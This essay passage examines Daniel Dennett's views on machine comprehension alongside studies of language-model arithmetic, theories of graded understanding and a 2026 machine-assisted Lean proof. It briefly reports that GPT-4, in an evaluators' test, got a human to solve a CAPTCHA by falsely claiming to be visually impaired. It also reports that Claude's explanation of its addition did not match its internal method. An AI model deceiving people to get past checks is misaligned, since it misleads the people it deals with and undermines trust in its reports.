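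*Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) tested how well a language model could imitate Dennett. The researchers trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, further on his writings, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. They collected four answers from the model for each question without choosing the best ones. Experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick out his answer from the five. They did better than chance but well short of what the researchers had expected, and readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary participants, who had to tell the model's answers from those of a human philosopher, were close to guessing. The model could produce passable imitations of Dennett's answers, though no one had reason to credit it with views of its own on subjects such as free will.

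In Dennett's argument, the danger does not depend on the program's lack of understanding, though the word "counterfeit" suggests that it does. A program that understood its conversations would still mislead people by posing as a human being, and it would still have nothing to lose by breaking its word.

Dennett's alarm about artificial intelligence came partly from Darwin's theory of evolution. He told Tufts Now that software copies itself with high fidelity and can mutate very fast, and that anything that does both will evolve. Farmers domesticated animals by controlling their reproduction, but rats and bedbugs live off people without such control, and he thought some software now did the same. On this account, a program can become dangerous the way a virus does, with no comprehension anywhere in the process. Susan Blackmore, who wrote *The Meme Machine*, had long predicted such replicators,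 and Dennett said recent experiments had shown them to be possible. He did not say which experiments, and his conclusion that "we're toast" without swift action goes well beyond them.

In the same interview he retold a story about GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, which had got a human worker to solve a website's "are you a robot?" puzzle by claiming to be visually impaired. Dennett said that it had apparently "figured out" that it was being tested and had escaped control. In OpenAI's own account, outside evaluators had set up the exercise and there was no escape, so Dennett had read too much into a machine's behaviour, which he had warned against for years.

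*Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), published in The Spectator the week after his death, quotes him in its headline as saying AI could signal the end of civilisation. In *Turing's Brainchild*, a commentary on Turing's 1950 paper for the Santa Fe Institute, he defended the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge by typed conversation that it is human. Whatever thinking is, he wrote, we should be able to observe it "through its objective effects in the world". In the debate with Chalmers he had regretted the test, because it rewards deception. The two opinions are compatible if the test is sound in principle but applied badly in short conversations with gullible judges. But he would still need a way to tell the effects of thinking from a good imitation of them.

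### A machine that can explain addition

Turing's machine can add but cannot explain addition, whereas a language model can define addition, teach it to a child and correct the child's mistakes. If the ability to explain is a sign of comprehension, as Dennett came to hold, this looks like a large step toward comprehension. Whether it is one depends on how the model's explanation relates to what it does when it adds.

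In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for the model out of units that respond to recognisable patterns, traced which units influenced which, and checked the result by suppressing units in the model itself. For 36 + 59 they found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer as something near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and uses what is in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

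Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the method Claude used. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations and had learned to add in some other way, and nothing in its training had forced the two to agree. This failing is milder than it may seem, because people are also unreliable about how they reach answers. Dennett thought that we learn about our own minds much as we learn about other people's, by asking questions and seeing what we say. Still, a fluent explanation is poor evidence of how the model does the task.

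Nikankin, Reusch, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method or from memory. They tested four openly available models, with 6 to 70 billion adjustable parameters, on problems with two numbers. They swapped internal activity between problems to find the parts that mattered, which came to roughly 1.5 percent of the neurons in each relevant layer. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule of thumb. For instance, one fires when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. Many of these rules combined usually single out the answer, though none does so alone. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general algorithm or a store of remembered sums.

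Dennett would have recognised the design, which is closer to his crowd of competing neurons than to Turing's orderly table. A biologist would not be surprised to find it in an animal. It also gives a reason for caution, since rules of thumb that fit the numbers seen in training may fail on others. Both studies, however, concern answers that a model produces at once, so they offer little evidence about what a model can do when it works through a problem step by step in writing.

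Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, used findings of this kind to argue for understanding by degrees. They distinguished three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has an internal unit or direction that links the different appearances of one thing, such as a bridge named in English, named in French or shown in a picture.
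- **Understanding of the state of the world:** it connects such concepts into facts and keeps track as the facts change.
- **Principled understanding:** it stops relying on separate facts and finds a compact procedure that covers them all.

Beckmann and Queloz's evidence for the highest level includes a small network that learned to add the way hours add on a clock face. It first memorised its examples and later developed a general procedure that also worked on sums it had never seen. They accepted that models often run such procedures alongside cruder ones, which makes the models' understanding unlike ours. By this standard, addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku falls somewhere in between, because the model uses a real, reusable procedure for the last digit and a rough estimate for the rest.

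This account explains "sorta" understanding by what happens inside the system, which improves on Dennett's version. He called a processor's grasp of addition partial because the processor did the job well enough. Beckmann and Queloz can say what the partial understanding consists of and what fuller understanding would look like, so there is something to measure.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, denied that any amount of learning from linguistic form alone yields meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, learns the patterns in their messages, and begins to answer in place of one of them, though it has never seen anything the words refer to. They predicted that when the other speaker is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus will have nothing useful to offer. Present language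 models answer such requests easily, so the prediction has failed for systems that learn from text on a vast scale. Bender and Koller's principle does not depend on the prediction, but it has lost its most persuasive illustration, and what remains is close to Searle's objection.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which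 a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Seven years earlier, Dennett had said that general AI was as far beyond Watson as Watson is beyond an abacus. He was estimating the distance to an autonomous, conscious agent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that anyone has built such an agent, but it does count against his reasons for thinking the distance so great. He had said that AI could not yet innovate beyond its databases, and no database contained such a proof.

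The question of comprehension has to be asked separately for checking the proof and for finding it. The program that checks a Lean proof works as a Turing machine does, step by small step, and needs no more understanding of prime numbers than a calculator has. It lets mathematicians be certain of the theorem before any of them has understood the proof. Finding the proof was different, because no table of rules specifies which of countless possible steps are worth taking. If Dennett was right that comprehension consists entirely of enough competence of the right kinds, the ability to find such a proof is a strong candidate for one of those kinds. Searle could accept every line of the proof and still hold that the program had only shuffled symbols.

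Someone who thinks that understanding comes in degrees has more to investigate. Mathematicians could ask Claude which steps carry the main idea, what would fail if one assumption were weaker, and how the method bears on a related problem. They would have to check its answers against both the mathematics and what happens inside the model, since Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe carrying the 1 without having done so.
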